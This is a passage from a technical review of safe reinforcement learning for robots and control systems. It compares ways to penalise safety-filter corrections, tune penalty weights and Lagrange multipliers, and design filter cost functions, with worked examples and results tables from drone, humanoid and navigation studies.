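The penalty distinguishes between the two aliased proposals. With w = 1, subtracting the penalty from the return gives a slope of −0.4 at 0.5 and −1.2 at 0.9, so both proposals move towards the safe range and the more distant one moves faster. When Kushwaha and Biron added such a penalty with w = 0.3, scaled to the size of the action range, all four stalled runs recovered and scored between 134 and 137. The next section discusses how large w should be.

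Markgraf and colleagues compare three places to put the penalty:

| Remedy | Position of the filter | How the penalty reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Environment | The algorithm subtracts it from each reward, so the ordinary critic includes it |
| Per-sample loss | Policy | The algorithm adds it directly to the quantity the actor minimises |
| Penalty critic | Policy | A second critic predicts all future penalties, and the actor lowers that prediction |

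A reward penalty alone does not fix the second arrangement, because its effect would reach the policy through the same Jacobian, which would cancel it. The per-sample loss avoids this because the algorithm directly differentiates the distance between the proposed and executed actions. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes penalties on constraint violations that earlier methods used for the same purpose.

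*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) still uses the per-sample loss, under the name "anticipation loss". There, the loss is also meant to make the filter more accurate by keeping corrections small. The filter relies on a linear approximation around the proposed action, which becomes less accurate as the correction grows.

The penalty critic is Markgraf and colleagues' own proposal. It values proposed actions and satisfies

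q_pen(s, p) = w‖p − φ(s, p)‖² + γq_pen(next state, next proposal)

The actor's update multiplies the task critic's gradient by the filter's Jacobian but uses the penalty critic's gradient directly. This gives a policy with a built-in filter the same long-run objective as one trained with a reward penalty.

Unlike the per-sample loss, a penalty critic includes later corrections. Suppose a proposal of exactly 0.3 needs no correction but leads to a state that forces a correction of 0.5, while a proposal of 0.2 leads to no corrections at all. The per-sample loss is zero for both. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty critic assigns 0.25 to the first proposal and zero to the second, so it favours moving inwards. The per-sample loss's effect on the policy shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. In Markgraf and colleagues' illustrations, a policy with the per-sample loss stopped at the edge,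 while the reward penalty and the penalty critic both brought it inside.

### Which remedy worked where

The experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering a point robot to a goal among three obstacles, and running a household's battery and heat pump. In the household task, the reward combined the electricity bill with the deviation from a target temperature, and the filter kept the rooms between 18 and 24 °C.

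Markgraf and colleagues used A2C for stochastic policies and TD3 (twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) for deterministic ones. They tried w = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, trained each version seven times, and tested every trained policy on ten random seeds. These are the average returns for TD3, where closer to zero is better and each remedy has its best weight:

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
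|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, building the filter into the policy was clearly worse on the three harder tasks, partly because several runs never converged. This fits the argument that zeros in the Jacobian do more harm than an imperfectly flat critic. Both remedies for the built-in filter improved its return on all four tasks.

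The reward penalty was less dependable. On the drone, it cut the average number of corrections per run from 194 to 46 and raised the return. On the pendulum and the household task, it lowered the return at every weight. In the household task with w = 1, it eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, so an absence of corrections does not necessarily mean that the policy has learned the task well.

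Whether the per-sample loss or the penalty critic worked better varied with where the best action lay relative to the set of safe actions. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum and the drone, whose best actions usually lie inside that set because both systems have to stay near a balance point in the middle of the safe set. It also did better on the household task, where the best action is sometimes inside the set of safe actions and sometimes beyond its edge, depending on whether comfort or cost matters more at the time.

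In the navigation task, at least one obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal. The action that would be best without obstacles is usually unsafe, and the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe set. Both remedies move the policy to that edge, but the per-sample loss does so more directly and without training a second critic. It scored −26.1, compared with −31.0 for the other remedy.

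These differences are small compared with the variation between tests, which had a standard deviation of about 20 in the navigation task. Picking the best of four weights afterwards also favours the remedies over the unmodified versions. The edge explanation is plausible because it follows from the mathematics, but only one task tests the case where the best action lies beyond the edge.

With A2C, the two unmodified arrangements gave identical results, as the proof implies. On the pendulum, both scored −177 and needed 170 corrections per run, so aliasing can be severe for stochastic policies too. The reward penalty raised the return to −24.6, and the per-sample loss, which here acts on the policy's mean, raised it to −7.1. On the drone, the reward penalty raised the return from −66.1 to −50.3, and the per-sample loss raised it to −58.6. On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse.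 Its unmodified return of −19.5 was already better than any TD3 result on that task, so it had little room to improve.

Differentiating through the filter slows training. Compared with placing the filter in the environment, it took about 3.6 times as long for navigation, 6 times for the pendulum and up to 12 times for the other two tasks. The navigation filter only checks whether one action belongs to a given set. The other filters have to check that every next state the disturbances could produce stays inside the safe set, so the optimisation problem to solve and differentiate is larger. The reward penalty added almost no time. On the drone, it matched the penalty critic's return in about a ninth of the time, which is a good reason to try it first.

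### Avoiding aliasing instead of compensating for it

Another approach replaces the projection with a filter that maps different proposals to different actions. Walter and colleagues study the ray mask, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set. If actions range from −1 to 1 and those up to 0.3 are safe, the centre is −0.35. The linear version shrinks all distances above the centre by the same factor. Their curved version moves safe proposals less.

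| Proposed action | Projection | Linear ray mask | Curved ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The Jacobian now has full rank, and every safe action is still available through some proposal, so the best achievable return does not change. But the filter also alters safe proposals, whereas a least-restrictive filter is attractive because it leaves them unchanged. The curved version alters them less by squeezing unsafe proposals together near the edge, where the slope becomes small again. Walter and colleagues suggest adding a distance penalty to this version.

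One shortcut for the ray mask is to replace its Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if the filter had not changed the action. This works if the best action is safe. If the best action lies outside the safe set, the policy settles where the line from the set's centre to that action crosses the set's edge, which is generally not the best safe action.

The smooth blend that Cao and colleagues use against chattering has a similar effect. When the safe action has weight λ, the executed action changes by 1 − λ for each unit of change in the proposal. With λ = 0.75, the executed action changes by a quarter as much as the proposal, and it stops responding to the proposal only when λ = 1.

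A team can also keep the projection but stop differentiating through it. Lin and colleagues first use the critic to find a better action within the safe set, then train the policy to reproduce that action. Gadipudi and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, in which the critic estimates values only for actions the machine has executed. The policy learns to imitate those actions, with more weight on the ones that turned out better than expected. In the number line example, the data would contain 0.3 but never 0.9, so the policy would have no overvalued proposal to copy.

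With this change, the teams of three robots collided in 8.0% of runs after the filter was removed, down from 98.3%. The remaining collisions happened because the filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions during training, so the policy had no examples of how to escape from one. Gadipudi and colleagues generated near-collisions artificially, computed the filter's action in each and trained the policy to imitate it. The robots then had no collisions in 300 test runs. The share that reached their goals fell from 99.9% to 93.4%, close to the 95% that the filter itself achieved in those scenes.

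## How heavily should the policy be penalised for being corrected?

A correction penalty gives the policy a gradient to follow where the filter has made the critic's estimates flat. Theory gives little guidance on how large the penalty should be. The separation theorem of Oh and colleagues needs no safety term in the reward, because behind a perfect filter the policy with the highest return is already the best safe one. In theory, a penalty of any weight need not lower that return, because the policy can propose the filter's safe action itself, with the same effect on the machine and no penalty. The weight matters in practice because policies explore at random, learn from limited data and often train behind imperfect filters.

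### Four kinds of penalty

Write r for the task reward at one step.

| Penalty | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Fixed, per violation | The sum of r − β on steps that break a constraint, and r on all others |
| Fixed, per intervention | The sum of r − κ on steps where the filter changes the action, and r on all others |
| By size of correction | The sum of r − α‖a_proposed − a_executed‖² |
| Lagrange multiplier | Average return − λ × (average cost − d), with λ adjusted during training |

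A penalty for safety violations suits training without a filter, because a working filter prevents the violations that would trigger it. The penalty can also come late, since a car that can no longer stop before a wall is not penalised until it crashes.

An intervention penalty applies as soon as the policy proposes an unsafe action, but it is the same size however unsafe the action is. The squared correction grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. With a Lagrange multiplier, the engineer chooses a limit d on some average quantity, such as the number of unsafe steps per run, and an algorithm searches for the penalty weight λ that meets it.

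### How much overshoot a weight allows

Suppose a policy trains without a filter and receives a reward of e for overshooting a limit by e, minus a penalty of αe². The net reward, e − αe², is largest at e = 1/(2α). A squared penalty therefore never removes the overshoot completely, because at the limit its slope is zero while the reward's slope is 1.

A fixed penalty β either leaves the overshoot unchanged or stops it entirely. If the machine can overshoot by at most 5, then β = 3 has no effect because the full overshoot still nets 2, while β = 6 stops it. An unsquared penalty αe also has a threshold, at α = 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the unsquared correction with a weight of exactly 1, but the filter acts during training, which changes the calculation.

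With the filter in place, a proposal that overshoots the limit by e still ends at the limit. The overshoot adds no reward and incurs a penalty of αe², so the best overshoot is zero for any positive weight α, and a much smaller weight should be enough.

Exploration complicates this because it adds noise to the policy's proposals during training. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reward rises by 1 for each unit the machine moves towards the limit. The last column of the table below gives the average proposal that then scores best.

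| α | Best overshoot, no filter | Best overshoot with filter | Best average proposal with filter and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.18 beyond the limit |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 beyond the limit |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 short of it |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.13 short of it |

When the penalty weight α is small, the policy does best by aiming past the limit, because the filter trims the samples that land beyond it and the others land closer to it than they otherwise would. When α is large, every sample beyond the limit incurs a large penalty, so the policy aims short of the limit and gives up reward that it could safely have had.

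### The drone study

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) tested these weights most directly. An earlier section compared a few of its policies. The full experiment examined three changes to training: passing every action through a predictive filter, subtracting α times the squared correction from the reward, and starting every run from a state the filter could certify as safe.

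On the simulated figure of eight, the drone could earn up to 1 point at each of 250 steps. The safety filter's position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so the drone could not earn a perfect score without leaving them. The team trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using five random seeds per version, and tested each policy from 100 safe starting states.

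They first trained all eight combinations of the three changes, with α = 1 wherever the correction penalty was used. Filtering almost eliminated violations during training, safe starts sped up learning, and the correction penalty made the actions smoother and raised the return. All three together gave the highest return and the fewest training violations, though two other combinations had smoother actions.

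The team then varied the weights. The β rows below are for policies trained with a fixed penalty per violation and none of the three changes. The α rows are for policies trained with all three changes. Chattering is measured with the filter on, as the rate of change of the action on the study's own scale.

| Weight | Return with filter | Return with filter removed | Rate of change of action | Training steps in violation |
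|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

For both penalties, the filtered return rises with the weight and then falls. At β = 1, a single violation cancels the reward of a perfect step, and training did not converge with larger values. The filtered return is not very sensitive to α, however. Scores varied by about 14 around each average, so the results do not clearly distinguish between α = 0.1, 1 and 10.

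The returns differ far more between penalty weights when the filter is removed. At α = 1, which gives the best filtered return, removing the filter reduces the return from 214.1 to 31.2. At α = 10, the filtered return is only 1.6% lower than at α = 1, and removing the filter leaves the average return unchanged. The policy trained at α = 1 therefore depends on the filter. The noise example suggests that this happens because, under a light penalty, a policy can do well by proposing excessive actions and relying on the filter to reduce them.

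A team that expects the filter to stay on could reasonably choose α = 1. If the filter might fail, or if a later version might correct different actions, α = 10 looks like a precaution with little downside. It also halves the rate of change of the action, and it gave the fastest learning of the four weights. The filter is still needed at α = 10, because the unfiltered scores varied by 50 and policies trained at every weight still broke constraints without the filter.

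For the real flights, the team trained new policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each five times. The maximum score was 375.

| Weight | Return | Rate of change of action | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

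Again, α = 1 had the highest return, but actions changed 39% faster than with β = 1. The violation penalty also gave higher return and smoother actions than α = 10. The stronger case for the correction penalty here is safety during training. Violations still occurred because the filter's constraints were soft and the simulator added noise, but a heavier α reduced them from 11.9% of steps to 2.7%.

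None of these numbers transfers directly to another machine, because α depends on the units of the action and the scale of the reward. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its squared correction by about 3,300.

### What the size of a correction leaves out

A small danger can require a large correction. Suppose one actuator hardly affects safety, so the filter has to change its command by 2 units to prevent a 0.2 m loss of clearance. Another affects safety strongly, and a change of 0.5 units prevents a 1 m loss. If the penalty is the squared correction, it is 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so it is 16 times larger for the lesser danger.

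Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, measure the danger itself. They use a safety index φ, which is zero or below in safe states and rises with danger, and define an "imaginary cost":

imaginary cost = φ(state after proposed action) − φ(state after executed action)

The filter executes the safe action, and a model of the machine predicts where the policy's proposed action would have led. Instead of weighting a penalty for corrections, the algorithm requires the largest predicted violation in each run to average no more than zero across runs. In a simulated navigation task with four hazards, policies trained this way broke constraints less often when run without the filter than policies penalised for the size of the correction. The method needs an accurate model during training, and the comparison covers only one task.

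Correction size can also miss danger when the filter's constraints are soft. If a filter can relax a constraint instead of correcting further, a worse proposal may lead to more relaxation but no larger correction. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, therefore combine three penalties. One grows with the correction, another with how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the third with the largest relaxation. Their correction term is

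exp(−size²/σ²) − 1

where the size reflects the correction's effect on the robot's contact forces, task and posture. This term never falls below −1, so a single drastic correction can't swamp the reward. With σ = 0.5, as in their main experiments, a size of 0.5 costs 0.63, a size of 1 costs 0.98, and anything larger costs almost the same. The term thus stops distinguishing between large corrections, but the barrier-condition penalty still does.

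Mohnot and colleagues fine-tuned two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, which make a humanoid robot follow recorded or generated movements. They placed obstacles in the robot's way and kept a barrier filter active. They also tested whether it helps to give the policy the distance to the nearest constraint, the speed at which the robot is approaching it, and the changes in action that would lead away from it.

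| Fine-tuning with the filter on | TWIST2: time in violation | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: time in violation | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or constraint information | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| Penalties only | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| Constraint information only | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| Both | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

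Penalties alone reduced violations slightly and made tracking worse. Without information about the obstacle's location, a policy has no basis for choosing which way to move, so a penalty can only make it more cautious in general. Constraint information alone improved safety more and did not harm tracking. Adding penalties then reduced violations further but made tracking somewhat less accurate. If a penalty makes a policy too cautious, the policy's inputs may therefore need to be changed before the penalty's weight.

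When a real humanoid reached past a basketball, the full method cut TWIST2's time in violation from 46.9% to 8.1%. Operators had to stop five of ten runs with the comparison policy and none with the new one. The comparison policy was trained without the filter, so these runs do not show how much the penalties contributed. With SONIC, time in violation fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but tracking error rose from 5.5 cm to 12.2 cm.

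Training code also has to attach the penalty to the action the policy proposed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* stores that action with the penalised reward in the policy's training data. Storing the executed action there would teach the critic that the safe action had caused the penalty.

### Adjusting the weight during training

A Lagrange multiplier replaces the choice of a weight with the choice of a limit. After each round of training, the simplest algorithm measures the average cost and updates the weight:

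new λ = max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

The weight λ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit d and falls when the cost is below it. The constant η sets how fast λ changes. The cost is usually a count of violations, but it could be the squared correction, in which case λ would have the same role as α.

The problem is that λ responds to the accumulated excess of cost over the limit. Suppose an extra unit of cost always earns one unit of reward, so the right value of λ is 1. The excess and λ both start at zero. In each round, the policy changes its cost by 0.5 × (1 − λ), and the algorithm then changes λ by half the excess.

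| Round | Excess cost | λ | Excess cost, damped | λ, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 9 | −1.02 | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.97 |
| 12 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

In the undamped version, λ keeps rising while there is any excess, so it peaks at twice the right value just as the excess disappears. The policy then becomes far too cautious, λ falls to zero, and the cycle starts again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, a standard technique that tends to overshoot. They added a term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. The damped columns add only the present excess to λ, which is enough to make the oscillation die out.

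Damping does not always help a policy meet its cost limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight simulated tasks, using 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off. They then compared the simple update with a PID version whose rate-of-change term was switched off. On the four navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 10, the simple update met the limit on all four and the PID version on only one. With a limit of 25, the PID version met it on three tasks and the simple update on one.

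They also found that a limit can reduce return far more on one task than on another. When a robot had to drive to a goal, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the simple update's return from 6.6 to 22.8. On the circle task, the same change made almost no difference. An engineer who picks a limit without knowing this trade-off may give up most of the task performance for a small reduction in cost.

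Two recent papers propose ways to make the updates steadier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) continuously estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them; the simple and PID updates are special cases of its formula. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses methods in which a neural network gives each state its own weight. Such a network can worsen the oscillation, partly because it generalises from dangerous states to nearby safe ones and penalises those too. The paper adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately, while the weights are still adjusting.

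If the limit is zero, the simple update can raise λ but never lower it, because average cost is never negative. One early accident can therefore leave a policy overcautious for the rest of its training.

### When reward and safety pull in opposite directions

Every weighted method adds two gradients, one that raises the return and one that lowers the risk. If they point in partly opposite directions, the sum may improve one objective at the other's expense. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) shows which fixed weights avoid this.

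A policy with two parameters might have a task gradient of (1, 0) and a risk-reducing gradient of (−1, 1). If the task has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, a small step improves both objectives only when w is between 0.50 and 0.67. If the risk-reducing gradient later becomes three times as long, the range moves to between 0.75 and 0.86, so no fixed weight improves both objectives at both times. A weight of 0.6, for example, worked before but now makes task performance worse.

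Hao and colleagues therefore remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the first case, this leaves (0.5, 0.5) for the task and (0, 1) for safety, and any positive mixture of the two improves both objectives. The algorithm sets the mixture from the lengths of the original gradients, so it needs no tuning while they conflict. If the original gradients are almost exactly opposed, the algorithm follows the safety gradient alone. The guarantee that both objectives improve assumes exact gradients and small enough steps, but training uses gradients estimated from samples.

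The method was compared with seven constrained or safety-aware baselines on four simulated navigation tasks. With a car, it broke a constraint in 0.5% of runs, compared with 48.5% for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and earned a higher return (28.6 against 25.8). With a racing car, it had the fewest violations, at 4.5%, but three baselines earned more reward. Because some violations remain, balancing gradients does not replace a filter where failure is unacceptable.

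Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the opposite failure, a policy that is safer than it needs to be. They prove that if the best unconstrained policies all exceed the cost limit, the best constrained policy uses the whole allowance. Their update follows the part of the reward gradient that leaves cost unchanged, and adds a push towards the limit from whichever side the policy is on. It is equivalent to using the weight

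λ = (g_r · g_c)/‖g_c‖² + η × excess cost/‖g_c‖

where g_r and g_c are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest. The algorithm calculates λ afresh at each update, so no multiplier builds up and overshoots. On one navigation task, it earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and stayed closer to the limit.

Using the whole allowance makes sense when the limit is on an average cost that the designer has accepted. If the cost is the size of the filter's corrections, the same update would push a cautious policy to trigger more corrections until it reached its allowance. The designer would then have to decide how much correction is acceptable, which is another form of the original question about α.

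## What should the filter's own cost function contain?

At every control step, the filter minimises a cost function that is separate from the correction penalty used to train the policy. In the basic filter, this function contains only the squared correction, and safety is a hard constraint. A designer can instead allow violations of a safety constraint and add a penalty for them, scaled by the slack weight, but this weakens the safety guarantee. A designer can also measure a correction by how much it harms task performance instead of by its size, which does not weaken the guarantee.

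### Hard limits and priced limits

Suppose the policy proposes an action of 1 and the filter's limit is 0.3. With a hard constraint, the filter executes 0.3. With a soft constraint, the action u may exceed the limit, but the filter pays for the excess. If the charge grows with the square of the excess, the filter solves

minimise (u − 1)² + λ(u − 0.3)²

where λ is the slack weight. The solution is u = (1 + 0.3λ)/(1 + λ). Like the squared penalty on a policy's overshoot, this charge never removes the excess completely: u is above 0.3 for every finite λ.

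If the charge is proportional to the excess, the problem becomes

minimise (u − 1)² + λ(u − 0.3), for u of 0.3 or more

Now u = 1 − λ/2 until λ reaches 1.4. At any higher weight, the filter executes exactly 0.3.

| Slack weight λ | Executed action, squared charge | Executed action, proportional charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.307 | 0.30 |

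The threshold of 1.4 is twice the correction of 0.7. If the policy proposed 2, the correction would be 1.7 and the threshold 3.4. A proportional penalty therefore matches a hard constraint only if its weight is at least twice the largest correction the filter will have to make.

Engineers soften constraints because a hard constraint can leave the filter with no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that this can happen to barrier filters when safety and actuator limits conflict. For example, the car from the first section is 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². Its spare distance h is −1 m, and with α at 1 per second the barrier condition requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². No available action meets this condition, so the solver reports failure instead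 of returning an action.

A filter with a soft barrier condition always returns an action, but that action depends on the weight given to violations. Suppose the policy proposes speeding up at 1 m/s² and the penalty is proportional to the violation. A weight of 6 or more then produces full braking, but with a weight of 4 the car brakes at only 1 m/s², even though a crash is coming.

For machines with linear dynamics and flat safety limits, Mousavi and colleagues avoid the slack by computing in advance where the hard conditions have a common solution. If the correction is measured in a suitable way, the filter reduces to an exact formula that clips the action, and it always has a safe solution inside a certified region.

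### Softening the goal instead of the barrier

The soft constraint need not be the safety constraint. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, study the kind of program that Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada analysed, with a hard barrier condition and a soft requirement to reduce V, the measure of the remaining distance to the goal. Here V is a control Lyapunov function, which means that some action can always reduce it at a required rate γ(V). At each step, the controller solves

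minimise ½‖u‖² + ½pδ²  
subject to dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + δ  
and dh/dt ≥ −αh

The slack δ is the shortfall in progress toward the goal, and p is its weight in the cost. The goal condition replaces a separate policy, so the cost penalizes the control effort ‖u‖² rather than the size of a correction to a policy's action. Because δ can be as large as necessary, the goal condition can never make the program infeasible.

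But a finite penalty also allows the controller to accept a shortfall when nothing is in the way. In one of Tan and Dimarogonas's examples, the machine drifts away from the goal at a speed equal to its distance x from it, and both V and the required rate are ½x². Holding the machine still at x takes an action of size x, which adds ½x² to the cost function. The resulting shortfall is also ½x², but it adds only px⁴/8. Close to the goal, the fourth power is much smaller than the square, so the controller uses a smaller action than holding still requires, and the machine drifts outwards until it comes to rest at a distance of √(2/p). This distance is 1.41 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 100.

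In a second example, the machine has position x and acceleration x + u. When the machine is at rest, the edge of the safe set is 7 units from the goal. The softened goal condition would let it stop √(112/(15p)) units from the goal.

| Slack weight p | Distance from the formula | Where the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | On the edge of the safe set, at 7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | Inside the safe set, at 2.7 |
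| 10 | 0.86 | Inside the safe set, at 0.86 |

Tan and Dimarogonas show that when the weight p is below 16/105, or about 0.15, no undesired equilibrium exists in the interior of the safe set. However, the machine then stops on the edge of that set, further from the goal than it would with a larger p.

Changing p may have no influence on an equilibrium at the edge of an obstacle. For example, if a machine would return to the origin by itself and an obstacle of radius 2 is centred at (0, 4), then the point (0, 6), directly behind the obstacle, is an equilibrium for every p. Both V and h increase in the same direction there, so a larger p only makes the goal condition push harder into the obstacle, and the barrier condition cancels the extra push.

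The paper proposes adding a nominal controller u_nom that meets the goal condition by itself, and replacing ‖u‖² in the cost with ‖u − u_nom‖². Where the barrier constraint is inactive, u_nom with zero slack then minimizes the cost. This makes the goal the only equilibrium in the interior of the safe set, for any value of p. In simulations with u_nom = −2x, the drifting machine reached the goal itself rather than just its neighbourhood, but the equilibrium at (0, 6) remained.

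When the program measures effort from a proposed action instead of from zero, it is an ordinary safety filter with one extra term. The proof assumes that the nominal controller reduces V at the required rate in every state, which engineers can seldom show for a neural network.

### Prices inside a learned filter

FAITH, which trains a filter network beside the task policy, uses a soft safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues train the filter to minimise the average of

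‖a_executed − a_proposed‖² + λ × max(0, Q_h(s, a_executed) + m)

Q_h is a critic's estimate of the worst violation that will follow the action, and m is a safety margin. Because the penalty is proportional to the excess, a finite λ can be enough, but the λ required depends on how steeply Q_h rises with the action. In the opening example, the excess rises by 1 per unit of action and the threshold for λ is 1.4. If Q_h rose by only 0.1 per unit, the threshold would be 14. The team starts with a network that passes proposals almost unchanged, then raises λ during training to a value far above 1.

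This loss also covers states where no safe action exists and a projection is undefined. Let a_λ be the action that minimises the loss and a_min the one with the smallest predicted violation. Since a_λ has the lower loss of the two,

λ(Q_h(a_λ) − Q_h(a_min)) ≤ ‖a_min − a_proposed‖² − ‖a_λ − a_proposed‖² ≤ D²

where D is the largest distance between any two actions. The predicted violation is therefore at most D²/λ above the minimum. For one action between −1 and 1, D² is 4, so λ = 100 keeps the violation within 0.04 of the smallest possible. For 29 actuators with the same range, D² is 116, and the same λ guarantees only 1.16.

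The bound holds for an exact minimiser of the loss, which a trained network only approximates. Training also minimises an average over examples, so a large error in a rare state may barely affect the average.

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter by trial and error with a reward of its own. The filter observes the state and the proposed action, chooses the executed action, and receives the sum of five terms:

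| Term | When it applies |
|---|---|
| −k₁ | The machine breaks a limit, by any amount |
| −k₂ × squared correction | Every step |
| +k₃ | The correction is smaller than a set threshold |
| +k₄ | Every step that the run continues |
| −k₅ | A severe violation ends the run early |

The weights k₁ and k₂ set the trade-off between safety and fidelity to the policy. If those were the only two terms, the filter would make a correction of at most √(k₁/k₂) to prevent one step of violation. With k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 1, that limit is about 3.2.

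The last two terms keep the filter from letting the machine crash to avoid correction penalties. Suppose the filter would need corrections with a penalty of 2 per step for the next 100 steps. An immediate crash would avoid the total penalty of 200, so without k₄ and k₅ it could be the filter's best choice.

These penalties apply only during training. The finished filter solves a small quadratic program that minimises the squared correction under hard constraints learned in training. Those constraints may be wrong, so Yin and colleagues provide a test to run afterwards. It searches all safe states and proposed actions for a combination where the filter would let the machine leave the safe set. If a mathematical bound shows that no such combination exists, the filter is safe for every policy. Training needs no model of the machine, but the test does, and it requires linear dynamics.

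The team compared filters on a simulated cart and pole, with 100 runs per setting. The proposals came from a conventional controller with added noise of mean n.

| Filter | Corrections, n = 0 | Violations, n = 5 | Corrections, n = 5 | Violations, n = 8 | Corrections, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% | – | 85.3% | – |
| Predictive | 0.00007 | 0 | 174.8 | Solver failed | – |
| Learned, ordinary network | 1.27 | 7.4% | 258.4 | 9.6% | 406.6 |
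| Learned, quadratic program | 0.07 | 0 | 164.1 | 0 | 402.9 |

Corrections are measured as the sum of their squares, and violations as the share of time steps in which a limit was broken. The ordinary network was also trained by reinforcement learning but still broke limits, which suggests that the quadratic program's structure contributed as much as the reward. The predictive filter was at a disadvantage because it planned with a linear model of a nonlinear machine. On a linear model of four connected water tanks, every filter was safe, and at the highest noise level the predictive filter needed smaller corrections than the learned quadratic program (9.3 versus 25.3).

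A penalty on corrections depends on which actions the policy proposes during training. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* instead penalises how much the filter blocks. Its filter places a straight boundary across the range of actions and blocks everything on one side. The reward is +1 for each step on which the machine stays safe and its learned model stays reliable, and −1/(1 − γ), or −100 when γ = 0.99, for a step that fails either test. The training update also subtracts c times the filter's restrictiveness, a number between 0 and 1. For a single action between −1 and 1, restrictiveness is the blocked share of the range, so a filter that blocks everything above 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.35c, however often the policy proposes actions above that limit.

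### What a correction costs the task

Squared distance penalizes changes to the action equally in every direction, but changes in some directions may harm task performance more than others. Suppose a machine has two actuators, the policy proposes (1, 1), and the filter must keep the sum of the two actions at 1 or below. Changing the actions by d₁ and d₂ raises the task cost by ½(d₁² + 9d₂²).

| Filter minimises | Executed action | Squared correction | Task loss |
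|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Task loss | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Both actions lie exactly on the limit. The second correction is larger, but it costs the task about a third as much.

The most direct way to use the estimated return Q(s, a) is to drop distance from the policy's proposed action from the cost function and choose the safe action with the highest Q. Gros and colleagues recommended this in 2020 and proved that it gives the best safe policy if Q is correct for all safe actions. A safely trained machine never tries unsafe actions, so Q may be wrong for them, and the filter must keep its constraint in case Q is highest for an unsafe action. Q-learning must also consider only safe actions when it estimates the return from the next state.

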